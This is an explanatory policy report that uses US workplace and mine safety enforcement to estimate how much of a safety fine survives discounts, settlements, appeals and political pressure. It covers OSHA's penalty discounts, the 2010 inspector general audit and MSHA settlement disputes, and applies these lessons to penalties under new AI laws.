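# How Durable AI Safety Penalties Would Be Against Political Pressure: Evidence from Workplace and Mine Safety Enforcement

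## How a safety penalty is issued and where it can be lost

A safety penalty is a fine that a public authority imposes on a company for breaking a safety rule. Most are civil penalties, which don't require a criminal conviction. California, New York and the European Union have recently included such penalties in their AI laws, but those laws are too new for anyone to know what happens to a fine when a powerful company objects to it. American workplace and mine safety agencies have been fining companies for about half a century, and those fines have shrunk at every stage between inspection and payment. Agencies discount, negotiate down or withdraw them, judges reduce them, and some companies never pay. Elected officials can pressure the people who make these decisions.

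Each fine is based on a finding, the official determination that a named company broke a named rule. A company can get rid of the finding as well as the fine. Durability is how much of the fine and the finding survives from first issue to final payment and public record.

### The agencies and the review commissions

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most private workplaces in the United States under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, or OSH Act. A state government may instead run its own agency, known as a state plan, if that agency is at least as effective as OSHA. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico do this for private employers, and OSHA monitors them. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) enforces safety rules in mines under the Mine Act of 1977. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, has noted that this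 act requires frequent inspections throughout the year. OSHA and MSHA both belong to the Department of Labor, whose Secretary the president can dismiss.

Neither federal agency has final authority over its own fines. An employer can contest an OSHA citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). In *Elmer Construction Corporation*, OSHRC describes itself as a body for settling disputes, independent of the Labor Department and without power to regulate. Mine operators can take their cases to a separate five-member commission, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. At both commissions, an administrative law judge hears the case first, and commissioners appointed by the president may then review the judge's decision. State plans have their own appeal bodies.

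### One citation, step by step

Suppose an OSHA inspector finds a crew working in an unprotected trench. The inspector takes photographs, interviews the workers and fills in a worksheet for each alleged violation, recording the hazard, who was near it and what the employer knew. OSHA's staff handbook, the *Field Operations Manual*, also requires every case file to include a diary sheet with a dated and initialled entry for each important event. OSHA normally has six months from the violation to issue a citation, the document that charges the company. The citation identifies the rule, describes the violation and sets a deadline for abatement, OSHA's term for removing the hazard.

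OSHA also classifies the violation. A violation is serious if the likely result of an accident would be death or serious physical harm. It is willful if the employer intentionally disregarded the law or showed what OSHA calls "plain indifference" to its workers' safety. To calculate the proposed penalty, OSHA starts from the severity of the likely injury and the probability that it will happen, then subtracts published discounts, such as those for small size, good faith and a clean record, one after another. Under the OSH Act, the commission, not OSHA, assesses the actual penalty.

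The company now has 15 working days to pay, settle or contest, and OSHA cannot extend that period. If the company does nothing, the citation and proposed fine become a final order under section 10 of the OSH Act, *Procedure for Enforcement*, and no court or agency may review it.

Within the same 15 days, the company or its workers can ask for an informal conference with the Area Director, who runs the local OSHA office. If the company asks for one, OSHA must offer the affected workers a chance to take part, though a settlement does not need their signature. The Area Director can cut the fine, move the violation to a less serious class (reclassification) or withdraw the citation where the evidence justifies it. A company that signs an informal settlement gives up its right to contest, and the agreement becomes a final order on the day of the last signature.

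If the company contests instead, lawyers from the Labor Department's Solicitor's office take over the case. A commission judge hears the evidence and may affirm, change or vacate (cancel) the citation and the fine, although OSHA and the company can still settle at any stage. The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless a commissioner calls the case up for review, and the losing side can then appeal to a federal appeals court. Contesting also gives the company some leverage, because a good-faith contest stops the deadline for fixing the hazard from running until there is a final order, unless the company disputes only the fine. The trench may stay unprotected in the meantime. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Evaluate the Impact and Use of Hundreds of Millions* (2010), an audit of OSHA's penalty reductions, named the fear of this delay as a driving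 factor behind them.

OSHA does not try to collect a penalty while a challenge is pending. Once payment is 30 days late, the agency sends a demand letter and adds interest. Later it can pass the debt to the Treasury, which may hire collection firms or deduct the money from other federal payments due to the company. Large debts are harder to waive at this point, because OSHA cannot waive $100,000 or more without approval from the Justice Department or the Treasury.

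Mine cases follow much the same path. MSHA holds its conference before it proposes a fine and, under its *Procedures for review of citations and orders*, vacates the citation if the facts show that no violation occurred. The operator then has 30 days to pay or contest the fine under *Notice of proposed penalty; notice of contest*. The big difference is that after a contest, the parties can settle the penalty only with the mine commission's approval. After a final order, a court must approve any reduction.

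### What the finding does apart from the fine

For a large company, the finding of a violation can matter more than the fine, mainly because it can raise the fine for the next violation. OSHA can charge a substantially similar violation as "repeated" only if the earlier citation became a final order before the new violation occurred. For an employer with more than 250 workers, the first repeat multiplies the base fine by five and the second by ten, up to the legal maximum. If the trench company persuades OSHA to withdraw its citation, its next unprotected trench counts as its first. A settlement that only reduces a serious violation to "other-than-serious" can also help, because the company may again qualify for the discount for a clean record.

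OSHA's policy is generally to look back five years for earlier violations, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that the agency need not follow its manual's time limit, according to The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules OSHA Not Bound By Field Operations Manual's Look-Back Period*. Federal OSHA cannot base a repeat charge on a state plan's citation, though it can use one as evidence that the employer knew of a danger.

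OSHA also uses findings to decide where to inspect. Its Severe Violator Enforcement Program concentrates inspections on employers with willful, repeated or uncorrected violations. In the Hawaii state plan's version (HIOSH, 2023), an employer normally becomes eligible to leave three years after it finishes fixing the hazards, or after two years if it meets extra conditions on its safety management.

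Injured workers may try to use a citation as evidence in a lawsuit, and courts differ on when to admit it. The inspector's testimony is harder to get, because Labor Department staff need a Deputy Solicitor's permission to testify or hand over files in a private suit. People can learn about a citation without going to court, because the employer must post it at the workplace, OSHA sends a free copy to the family of a worker who has died, and anyone can search an employer's inspection history online. If OSHA withdraws the citation, the employer must post the withdrawal letter in the same place for three working days.

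### Measuring what survives

Let r1 be the share of a fine that remains after the first stage, r2 the share of that remainder left after the second, and so on. The surviving share is then

S = r1 × r2 × ... × rn

and the penalty that a company can expect when it decides whether to obey the rule is

expected penalty = (chance of being caught) × (nominal fine) × S.

The nominal fine is the amount before any discount. To measure only what happens after the agency has announced a proposed penalty, leave out the factor for published discounts. Here is an example with invented numbers:

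| Stage | Share kept | Fine remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal fine | | $1,000,000 |
| Published discounts | 0.80 | $800,000 |
| Settlement | 0.60 | $480,000 |
| Appeal | 0.90 | $432,000 |
| Collection | 0.90 | $388,800 |

No single stage seems to reduce the penalty drastically, yet S is only 0.39. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $38,880, compared with $100,000 based on the nominal fine alone. If obeying the rule costs $30,000, the company still saves money by obeying.

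Now suppose the company believes that, if fined, it would have a 50% chance of getting a governor to cancel the whole amount. That belief halves S to 0.19 and brings the expected penalty down to $19,440. Breaking the rule is now cheaper than complying, even though no inspector has visited and no fine has been issued. To restore the original expected penalty, the government would have to double either the fine or the chance of being caught. A waiver costs the public more than one fine if other companies conclude that they could get the same treatment, because that belief lowers S for them too.

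The formula has three limits. An average S can overstate how well penalties hold up against well-connected companies, whose own S may be far below the average. The formula also ignores delay. OSHA charges no interest until after the final order, so a long appeal works like an interest-free loan. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar paid five years late is worth about 78 cents. Finally, S counts only money. A settlement may keep 90 percent of the fine but delete the word "willful", or keep the whole finding but drop the fine, so the finding's outcome needs a separate entry (intact, downgraded or removed).

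### Three reasons for a reduction

A low S does not prove political interference, because many reductions follow a published policy. For example, a company with 20 employees normally gets a size discount that OSHA offers to every company that small, and anyone with the manual can check the arithmetic. Settlement concessions mostly follow published policy too, provided that the Area Director stays within the authority OSHA has published and gets something in return, such as a better safety program. However, they are harder to check because no outsider could predict the amount.

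Other reductions are justified because they correct a legal or factual error. The inspector may have cited the wrong standard, or new facts may show that no worker was exposed to the hazard. In the 1985 Supreme Court case *Cuyahoga Valley Railway v. United Transportation Union*, the Labor Secretary had withdrawn a citation because the federal railroad regulator, not OSHA, had jurisdiction over the hazard.

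Political override occurs when a fine or finding is reduced or dropped because elected officials or their staff pressed for it, rather than because of the law or the evidence. It can be hard to distinguish from the correction of an error. For example, a governor's aide may call on a company's behalf, and the agency may then find a real flaw in the citation. The useful test is whether a company with the same facts but no access to the governor would have got the same result.

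The case file is the first place to check whether a citation was withdrawn to correct an error or because of political pressure. OSHA requires a written justification in the file when an Area Director withdraws a whole citation, and workers' representatives must have had a chance to give their views unless the change is purely technical. An honest correction should therefore leave a dated new fact, a reason that refers to it, and the signature of an official with the authority to act. A political override would look more like a withdrawal within days of a call from a politician's office, with no new evidence in between and no similar favor for comparable companies.

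Missing documentation in a case file adds to suspicion of political influence but is weak evidence by itself. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined a random sample of 180 case files and estimated that Area Directors had documented no justification for 49 percent of the reductions they granted in informal settlements, worth $31.8 million over two years. Politicians are unlikely to have influenced more than a few of these.

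Mine law makes more of the reasoning public. A Senate committee complained in 1977 that officials were bargaining down mine fines off the record, and Congress responded by requiring the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission to approve settlements of contested penalties. The commission considered how far that requirement goes in *Secretary of Labor v. Crimson Oak Grove Resources LLC* (2024). In one of the cases, MSHA had proposed $6,858 for each of five citations. The Secretary agreed to vacate one, the operator accepted another, and the two sides agreed to lower the negligence rating and the fine on the other three. The judge asked whether vacating the citation was part of the bargain and, if so, what justified it. The Secretary would not answer, citing *Cuyahoga Valley* to claim unreviewable discretion to vacate citations.

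The commission sided with the judge, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the Secretary's challenge in *Secretary of Labor v. Knight Hawk Coal, LLC* (2026). *DC Circuit Dismisses Labor Secretary's Bid to Scrap Citations* (Howard, 2026) reports that the department had claimed the same discretion to remove the "significant and substantial" label, which brings stricter penalties. The Secretary can still withdraw OSHA citations freely, because the OSH Act has no matching clause on settlements and, under *Cuyahoga Valley*, the review commission cannot second-guess a decision to withdraw one.

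## Standard discounts that shrink fines before anyone objects

OSHA applies its published discounts when it calculates the proposed penalty, so a fine can lose most of its value before the company sees the citation, without anyone asking for leniency. Any company that qualifies can get the discounts, and most do. But OSHA sets the percentages itself, so an administration can lower almost every fine at once by changing them.

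### How OSHA calculates a fine

In the OSH Act, Congress capped the fines and told officials to consider the gravity of the violation, the size of the business, the employer's good faith and its history of violations. It let the agency decide how much each factor would change a fine. The cap for a serious violation rose from $1,000 in 1971 to $16,550 in 2025, according to former Labor Department official Jordan Barab's *White House Cancels 2026 OSHA Penalty Increases* (2026). The cap for a willful or repeated violation is now $165,514. Both caps normally rise with inflation, but the Department of Labor (2026) cancelled the 2026 increase because the government had not published a price index for October 2025.

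An inspector starts with gravity, which combines severity and probability. Severity is high if the likely injury is death, permanent disability or an irreversible illness, medium if it would put a worker in hospital for a time, and low if it would need only minor treatment. Probability is either "greater" or "lesser". A worker who spends four hours a day next to an unguarded blade faces a greater probability of injury than one who passes it twice a year. High severity with greater probability makes a high-gravity violation, low severity with lesser probability makes a low-gravity one, and every other combination is moderate. OSHA attaches a dollar amount to each level and then applies the discounts in OSHA's current manual:

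| Discount | Who qualifies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1–25 employees | 70% |
| | 26–100 employees | 30% |
| | 101–250 employees | 10% |
| Good faith | Employers with an effective safety program | 15% or 25% |
| History | Employers never inspected, or inspected in the past five years with no serious violation | 20% |
| Quick fix | Employers that make a lasting repair, usually within five days | 15% |

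OSHA applies each discount to what the previous one left. At their largest, the four discounts leave 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.153, so a small employer that earns all four in full owes about 15 percent of the starting amount, unless that falls below OSHA's minimum.

OSHA allows fewer discounts for worse violations. High-gravity and willful violations qualify only for the size and history reductions, and repeated violations qualify for only the size reduction. Even so, if OSHA started from the $16,550 cap, a company with 25 or fewer workers and a clean record would owe $3,972 for a hazard likely to kill someone. For serious willful violations, employers with 20 or fewer workers get an 80 percent size discount.

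Area Directors can refuse to apply the discounts for reasons OSHA lists, including a death, unpaid OSHA fines and the employer's placement in the Severe Violator Enforcement Program. They must explain a refusal in the case file, but they don't have to explain applying the standard percentages. Refusing for a reason not on the list also requires the regional office's approval.

### The July 2025 policy change

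On July 14, 2025, the Department of Labor (2025) announced larger discounts. Until then, only employers with 10 or fewer workers could get a 70 percent discount for their size.

A hypothetical machine shop with 20 employees has a missing blade guard, which the inspector rates as a moderate-gravity violation with an illustrative starting fine of $10,000. OSHA inspected the shop two years ago and found nothing serious. The shop has a written safety program with small gaps, and it installs a new guard four days after the inspector points out the problem. The glossary of the inspector general's 2010 audit lists the older discounts for a firm this size as 60 percent for size and 10 percent for history. The older quick-fix discount, also described there, required a repair within 24 hours.

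| Step | Older rules | Rules since July 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After size discount | $4,000 (60% off) | $3,000 (70% off) |
| After good-faith discount | $3,400 (15% off) | $2,550 (15% off) |
| After history discount | $3,060 (10% off) | $2,040 (20% off) |
| After quick-fix discount | $3,060 (none) | $1,734 (15% off) |

The fine drops by 43 percent, even though the hazard and the shop's conduct are the same in both columns. The department presented the change as help for small businesses, but it also lowers fines for larger companies because the history and quick-fix discounts have no size limit. On the same facts, a company with 1,000 employees would have owed $7,650 under the older rules and would owe $5,780 now.

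The change needed no vote in Congress and took effect on the day it was announced. A later administration could reverse it just as quickly. The discounts also covered open investigations in which OSHA had not yet issued a penalty. Deputy Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling argued that small employers acting in good faith should not face the same penalties as large ones with "abundant resources". States that run their own plans may keep their existing penalties because the new policy does "not result in more stringent enforcement", according to OSHA's *Are state plans required to adopt similar guidelines?*

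Every company with the same facts gets the same discount, so this was not political override as defined earlier. Elected officials can still weaken penalties this way, and an investigator looking for political influence in the machine shop's case file would find only a correct calculation.

The latest national averages are of little use for judging the effect of the change, because they cover the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, only eleven weeks after the change. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, a summary of the 2026 report by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, puts the average fine for a serious violation that year at $4,678 for federal OSHA, or 28 percent of the cap, and $2,720 for state plans. In cases where a worker died, the median fine was $16,550 for federal OSHA and $10,550 for state plans. The federal median equals the cap for one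 serious violation, possibly because Area Directors often withhold discounts after a death, though fines for several discounted violations could add up to the same amount.

### The inspector general's 2010 audit

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General gives the fullest account of how much the discounts reduce fines. Its auditors examined 49,192 federal inspections that OSHA opened between July 2007 and June 2009, which led to 142,187 citations. Reductions cut the total fines from an initial $523.5 million by $351.2 million, or 67 percent, and 98 percent of citations received some reduction. The average fine per inspection fell from $10,642 to $3,499. The final amounts may be even lower, because the auditors' data ended in September 2009, when some employers were probably still contesting their fines.

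| Employees | Starting amount ($m) | Inspectors' discounts ($m) | Later reductions ($m) | Final penalty ($m) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 290.8 | 199.5 | 27.5 | 63.8 | 22% |
| 26–100 | 112.9 | 53.7 | 21.0 | 38.2 | 34% |
| 101–250 | 38.7 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 18.1 | 47% |
| Over 250 | 81.1 | 6.1 | 22.8 | 52.2 | 64% |
| All | 523.5 | 270.1 | 81.1 | 172.3 | 33% |

More than three-quarters of the reductions came from discounts that inspectors applied before OSHA issued the citation. The size discount alone removed $224 million. Informal settlements removed another $68.3 million, and the department's lawyers and the judges removed $12.8 million. The published discounts left 48% of the original penalties, and the later stages left 68% of that, so the surviving share S was 0.33.

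By contrast, employers with more than 250 workers, the largest group, got less than 8 percent off from the inspectors' discounts but 28 percent off later, mostly in informal settlements. A large AI company would be in this group on OSHA's scale, so it would have much more to gain from negotiating than from the standard discounts.

#### The reductions that the auditors questioned

The auditors concluded that as much as $127 million of the reductions may have been inappropriate. Clear mistakes made up only a small part of this sum. OSHA exceeded its own limits on size discounts by $2.3 million, and it gave $1.1 million in history discounts to 1,400 employers that had violations in the previous three years. These errors total about 1 percent of all the reductions. For example, 5M Construction of Guam had 150 employees and should have received 20 percent off for size, but in five inspections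 OSHA gave it 40 or 60 percent off on some violations, at a cost of $17,100.

A much larger amount, $91.8 million, went to small employers with more serious violations. OSHA's policy allowed officials to limit the size discount for a small employer that showed little concern for safety, but 97 percent of the 25,457 violations in this group received the full discount. The auditors called the result an "entitlement". For example, OSHA cited Buzzell Tree Service in New Hampshire for willful violations after a falling pine killed an employee. The company's total fine fell from $152,500 to $12,125, and the 80 percent size discount accounted for $112,000 of that reduction. OSHA's rules allowed the discount, so the dispute is over whether officials should have limited it.

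The remaining $31.8 million was an estimate of the reductions made in informal settlements with no documented justification. The auditors grouped the 84 OSHA area offices with such reductions by the number and size of the reductions, drew six offices at random, and then drew 30 inspections from each. They were 90 percent confident that the true amount lay between $14.9 million and $48.7 million. Their test of the inspectors' discounts was more reliable, because they could recalculate those discounts from OSHA's database. They also checked 35 of the 536 inspections with the largest excess discounts against the original files and found no discrepancies.

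Most of the settlements without a documented reason were expedited settlements, in which OSHA offered to cut the penalty by 30 to 60 percent if the employer gave up its right to contest and fixed the violations. OSHA had used these settlements since 1996 under a draft policy that it had never made final. Of the six offices in the sample, only Denver recorded and tracked the extra safety improvements that employers made in return. In Pennsylvania, Penn Builders accepted an expedited settlement over missing fall protection and certified that it had fixed the problem. OSHA later cited the company under the same standard at another site, and at a third site a worker fell from scaffolding and died.

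#### Whether the discounts made workplaces safer

OSHA could not tell the auditors whether $351.2 million in penalty reductions had made any workplace safer, because it had never properly evaluated the reductions. In 1992, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had already looked for a link between lower penalties and more thorough repairs and could not establish one.

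The auditors found signs that the discounts were not encouraging better behavior as intended. They identified 4,791 employers with serious violations in at least two inspections. These employers received $86.6 million in reductions, and half of them violated a similar standard again. This does not prove that full fines would have worked better, because 98 percent of citations received a reduction, leaving few full fines for comparison. A proper test would compare similar employers who paid different shares of their fines, for example because OSHA had phased in a new discount region by region.

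The head of OSHA replied that the law requires the agency to weigh size, good faith and history, and that it therefore had no discretion over specific reductions. The auditors clarified two of their eleven recommendations but kept their conclusions. They agreed that OSHA must consider the factors but argued that it can still decide how much each should count in a particular case. The auditors had the stronger argument, because OSHA's policy already let officials limit the size discount, and the agency has since changed the percentages while the four factors stayed the same.

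### The case for discounts

OSHA's main practical argument is that companies fix hazards sooner when they accept a smaller fine than when they contest a larger one. Officials also told the auditors that court cases can backfire. After a garage collapse killed four people in Atlantic City in 2003, OSHA proposed $98,500 in fines against Fabi Construction. The company got the fines reduced to $16,500, and a federal appeals court then awarded it $165,304 for its legal costs.

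Mine enforcement offers some support for this argument. In 2007 GAO reported that contested fines in underground coal mines averaged $1,107 and uncontested ones $176, and it predicted that higher fines would bring more appeals. Three years later, OSHA officials cited MSHA's growing backlog of contested cases as a reason to keep their own penalties down. The difference in averages is not conclusive, because the contested violations were also more serious and operators might have fought them whatever the fine.

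However, employers did not have to do anything in return for most of OSHA's discounts. The size discount depends on headcount, and a company keeps it whether it repairs the hazard at once or contests the citation for years. The quick-fix discount does reward fast repair, but OSHA granted it for only 1,057 of the 74,217 potentially eligible violations in the audit period. It reduced fines by a total of $0.2 million, about a thousandth of the reduction from the size discount. The July 2025 rules give employers more time to qualify, which may make the quick-fix discount more useful.

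Fairness is a stronger argument for the small-firm discount, because a $16,550 fine could threaten a roofing firm with five workers but would barely affect a national builder. The auditors objected that small employers had the worst safety record, with the most inspections, deaths and high-gravity violations. But these figures appear to be totals, and there are far more small firms than large ones. Without rates per worker, they can't show that a small firm is more dangerous. Fairness also doesn't require a discount for every small firm. OSHA could keep the discount for firms with a first, moderate violation and withhold it after a death, as its manual already permits.

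### MSHA's points system

MSHA adds points for each aggravating factor instead of taking percentages off. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of penalty amount; regular assessment*, the maximums are:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Size of the mine and the company controlling it | 25 |
| Number of past violations | 25 |
| Repeat violations of the same standard | 20 |
| Negligence | 50 |
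| Gravity | 88 |

MSHA adds up the points and converts the total into a fine. The fine is $168 for 60 points or fewer, $4,152 for 100 points, and the maximum of $90,649 for 140 or more. Over most of the scale, nine extra points roughly double the fine. MSHA then takes off 10 percent if the operator fixes the violation on time, and it may reduce the fine further if the operator shows that paying would threaten its business.

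The scale set much lower fines before April 2007. GAO compared the old and new formulas using a violation at a large coal mine, where the operator was moderately negligent and an accident was highly likely to make two miners miss some days of work. The old formula gave 50 points and a fine of $878, and the new one gave 107 points and $4,810. Today the fine for 107 points is $7,267. The old rules also set a flat $60 fine for violations unlikely to hurt anyone, which accounted for about 60 percent of penalties between 1996 and 2006. They also took 30 percent off for prompt repair.

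Because the scale is steep, the fine depends heavily on the inspector's ratings. If an official lowered the gravity rating in GAO's example by ten points, the fine would fall from $7,267 to $3,263. MSHA also uses a separate procedure, the special assessment, for violations that it thinks the normal formula doesn't suit. MSHA's *Special Assessment General Procedures* (2025) allows its assessment office to raise or lower the resulting fine by 25 percent, or by more if the facts are unusual.

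The points themselves are harder to change than OSHA's discounts because they are part of a federal regulation. MSHA had to go through formal rulemaking and publish a cost-benefit analysis to raise them in 2007. An administration that wanted to lower them would normally have to do the same and give unions and miners' families time to object, but it could encourage milder ratings without taking any of these steps.

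### The fall in large mine fines after 2001

Journalists suspected something like this in early 2006, after accidents had killed 24 miners in two months, 12 of them at the Sago Mine in West Virginia. *U.S. Is Reducing Safety Penalties for Mine Flaws* (Urbina and Lehren, 2006), a data analysis for The New York Times, reported that MSHA had cited the mine's operator 273 times since 2004, but no fine had exceeded $460.

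Urbina and Lehren found that the median "major" fine, meaning one above $10,000, had fallen by 13 percent since 2001, from $25,000 to $21,800. The share of major fines set at the legal maximum fell from one in five in 2003 to one in ten in 2004. They linked the decline to the Bush administration's wish for a more cooperative relationship with mining companies, and a former MSHA official from the Clinton years agreed. CorpWatch's *Under Bush, mine-safety enforcement eased* reports that the newspaper company Knight Ridder had also counted nearly 10 percent fewer major fines than in 2001.

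MSHA disputed Knight Ridder's analysis. It said the number of major fines fell by less than 6 percent between 2001 and 2005, and was over 51 percent higher in 2004 than in 2001. It also said the Bush administration had issued an average of 108 major fines a year, compared with 83 under its predecessor, and that the average final amount had risen by nearly 38 percent. The higher average does not refute the Times, because a few very large fines can raise the average while the median falls. With only about a hundred major fines a year, the results also depend heavily on which years are compared.

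The best evidence of a decline concerns the largest fines. Officials proposed the legal maximum against coal operators 118 times from 1996 to 2000 and 37 times from 2001 to 2005, according to figures in EHS Today's *Report Rips Bush Administration for Mine Safety Record*. A new formula cannot explain the drop, because the penalty structure was by then 25 years old, as MSHA's acting head acknowledged in EHS Today's *MSHA Revises Penalty Structure*. Either mines committed fewer of the worst violations or officials punished such violations more leniently. MSHA's spokesman favored the first explanation, noting that coal mining deaths had reached a record low of 22 in 2005. But deaths across all types of mining had barely changed in three years, and none of the published counts compares fines for similar violations before and after 2001.

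## Settlements that lower the fine and rewrite the finding

Once an agency has proposed a fine, the company can try to bargain it down. The inspector general's 2010 audit showed that employers with more than 250 workers got most of their OSHA fine reductions at this stage. Companies can also bargain over the finding, and a company may pay the full fine if OSHA agrees to remove the word "willful" from the citation.

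### Who negotiates and what they can trade

At the informal conference, the Area Director bargains with the company's managers. If the company brings a lawyer, OSHA encourages the Area Director to ask for one too. Area Directors cannot settle informally if the case affects other jurisdictions or is "egregious", OSHA's term for violations so bad that it fines each instance separately.

In a settlement, the company may want a lower fine, a milder finding, or more time to pay or to fix the hazard. In return, it promises to correct the violations and improve its safety program, for example by hiring a consultant. A large company can also agree to look for the same hazard at all its sites. When a settlement changes the citation, OSHA's standard wording makes these promises part of the required repairs, so a company that breaks them has failed to correct a cited violation.

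OSHA's manual contains two tests for changing the class of a violation. One passage allows a change if evidence at the conference justifies it. Another, taken from a 2013 memorandum, lets the Area Director change the class to settle a case if the company is fixing the hazards and improving its safety program. Reclassification under the second test rewards cooperation instead of correcting an error, so two companies that did the same thing can end up with different findings.

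If the talks fail and the company contests, the Area Director records the last offer in the case file and can no longer honor it. Any deal then needs the approval of the Solicitor's lawyers. Workers gain a stronger position at this point because they can become parties to the case and join the settlement talks, according to National COSH's guide for workers, *Keep the Job Safe and Healthy*.

### What each change does to the finding

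| Change in the settlement | Effect on the fine | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Willful becomes serious | Maximum falls from $165,514 to $16,550 | Can still support a repeat charge, but a criminal case becomes much harder |
| Willful becomes "unclassified" | Can stay at the full amount | Should still support a repeat charge, but the willful label is gone |
| OSHA groups several violations | One fine replaces several | Each broken rule usually stays on the citation |
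| OSHA deletes a violation | That part of the fine disappears | Cannot support a repeat charge |
| Company denies or limits its admission | None | The finding still counts with the agency but is harder to use in a lawsuit |

The criminal consequence matters most after a death, because the OSH Act allows prosecutors to charge an employer over a fatal violation only if it was willful. *OSHA's Discount on Danger* (McCluskey, McGarity and colleagues, 2016) argues that reclassifying a willful violation rules out prosecution. That may be slightly too strong, since the Justice Department decides for itself whether to prosecute. But prosecutors would have to prove that a violation was willful after the Labor Department had agreed to stop calling it that.

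A company can also lose business because of the label. Some contractors must report OSHA violations to databases that their customers use to choose suppliers. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, warns that a willful or repeat violation often stops such a contractor from winning new work or keeping existing customers.

#### The "unclassified" label

OSHA created the unclassified label for employers willing to pay to avoid this damage. Clark (1991), who ran OSHA's compliance programs, explained the reasoning to its regional offices in *Section 17 Designation*. She argued that Congress had created the classes so that fines would match the seriousness of violations. If an employer paid all or almost all of the fine and made other significant concessions, the law's purpose was met and the class was secondary. In her view, OSHA could use the label without conceding that the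 violation wasn't willful. Clark also allowed it when an employer had substantial reasons to question the class but would pay in full. She ruled it out where the original class was clearly too high.

The best-documented example followed a death at Kraft Foods' Oscar Mayer plant in Madison, Wisconsin. On December 23, 2001, a release of 394 pounds of ammonia killed Tim Hubacher, a maintenance worker, and seriously injured a colleague. Kraft settled in June 2002, before OSHA had issued any citations. It paid the full $211,000 fine, and OSHA changed a violation directly related to the death from willful to "unclassified".

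The workers' union was outraged, and its president asked the Labor Secretary to review the case and to stop settling fatality cases informally. OSHA (2002) replied that the deal had brought prompt repairs for the plant's 1,650 remaining employees, and training and procedures that went beyond OSHA's rules. Kraft also shared the lessons with about 18,000 workers at its other sites. OSHA had resolved several hundred accident investigations with unclassified citations since 1989.

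Kraft's surviving share S was therefore 1, although the settlement removed the official statement that a fatal violation was willful.

Two years later, defense lawyers speaking anonymously claimed that OSHA had stopped making these deals because of "political heat" from a series of New York Times articles. An OSHA spokesperson denied any change in policy, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Backs Tougher Enforcement Policy, Lawyers Say* (2004). If the lawyers were right, outside pressure made OSHA stricter. Clark's memo had let regional administrators delegate approval to Area Directors. OSHA's National Office must now approve each unclassified settlement, which makes the practice more consistent but also brings the decision closer to political appointees.

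### How far fines fell after workers died

McCluskey and her colleagues wrote their study for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favors stronger regulation. They used Labor Department data to compare the proposed and final penalties in private-sector cases that OSHA opened and closed between January 20, 2009, and June 8, 2016. OSHA had already applied the published discounts to the proposed penalties.

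| Type of case | Number | Median proposed | Median final | Median cut | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatality investigations, all violations | 1,773 | $7,900 | $5,800 | 25% | $9.45m |
| Complaint investigations, willful violations only | 239 | $49,500 | $21,000 | 47% | $7.91m |
| Poultry plants, all violations | 245 | $7,000 | $4,718 | 40% | $2.18m |

(The median cut is the middle value of the individual cuts, so it doesn't equal the difference between the two medians.)

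OSHA seems to have reduced fines less after a death, though half of those cases still ended with fines of $5,800 or less. Fines for willful violations fell the most. Reclassification could explain part of that drop, because it lowers the maximum fine, but the study did not count how many violations were reclassified.

The figures have other weaknesses. They include cuts made by judges and government lawyers as well as Area Directors, although McCluskey and colleagues note that OSHA settles most cases informally. They also leave out every case that was still open. The fatality sample contains no investigation that began after 2012, so some of the hardest-fought cases are probably missing.

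Several companies in the study had their fines cut by exact round percentages. In 2011 Russell Walker, aged 29, died in the unguarded drive shaft of a box-making machine at Horn Packaging in Massachusetts. The chief executive had ordered production to restart days after a technician warned that the machine had no proper guards. OSHA charged one willful and 11 serious violations, then cut the proposed fines by exactly 40 percent in an informal settlement, from $130,300 to $78,180. Walt Disney World got exactly 20 percent off after a monorail driver died there, and Koser Iron Works, a Wisconsin steel fabricator, got exactly 30 percent off. Allen Family Foods, a Delaware poultry processor, also got exactly 30 percent off on two occasions, once from an OSHA Area Director and once after contesting the case.

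Such round percentages suggest that the two sides agreed on an overall discount instead of recalculating each violation from new evidence. OSHA's policy allows this bargaining, but it makes honest corrections hard to recognize, because the same 30 percent could reflect a weak citation, a valuable promise or an Area Director's habit. The public may not notice the cut. OSHA had issued a press release about Koser's proposed fine of $102,180 before reducing it by $30,654.

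### The mine commission's power to refuse

Section 110(k) of the Mine Act requires the commission's approval before a contested penalty is "compromised, mitigated, or settled", so a mine operator that wants a contested fine reduced has to give a judge reasons. The OSH Act uses almost the same words but requires only that the Secretary publish a statement of reasons in the Federal Register, and no one outside the Labor Department has to accept those reasons.

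#### The American Coal dispute

The Labor Department spent years trying to limit the mine commission's review of settlements. In 2012 the commission confirmed that its judges could examine them closely. The department then chose as its test case a settlement with the American Coal Company, which had contested 32 citations from 2010. The settlement cut every fine by 30 percent and left the citations as written. The department gave no facts about the violations and said only that the deal served the public interest.

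Judge William Moran refused to approve the settlement in *Secretary of Labor v. The American Coal Company* (Moran, 2014), opening his order by asking, in Latin, who will guard the guardians. The Labor Department wanted the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission to adopt the more deferential standard that a federal appeals court applies to settlements by the SEC, the financial regulator. The commission declined in 2016 and upheld Moran's decision in full. The department appealed to the D.C. Circuit but withdrew its petition in March 2017.

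The department then gave Moran a fuller explanation. It feared that a judge might lower the negligence or gravity ratings on 14 of the citations and cancel another. If it lost on all 15, the fines would fall by about half, so a 30 percent cut seemed a fair compromise. Moran refused again because he found it implausible that 32 different violations would each deserve the same discount.

This time the commission overruled him. In *Secretary of Labor v. The American Coal Company* (2018), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission held that a settlement must be fair, reasonable, appropriate under the facts and protective of the public interest. The parties must supply facts, but they don't have to admit that the case is weak or justify the exact percentage reduction. A judge must also give weight to what happens to the finding. The commission held that Moran was wrong to dismiss the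 value of leaving the citations as written, because an intact record could help the department in future cases against the same company.

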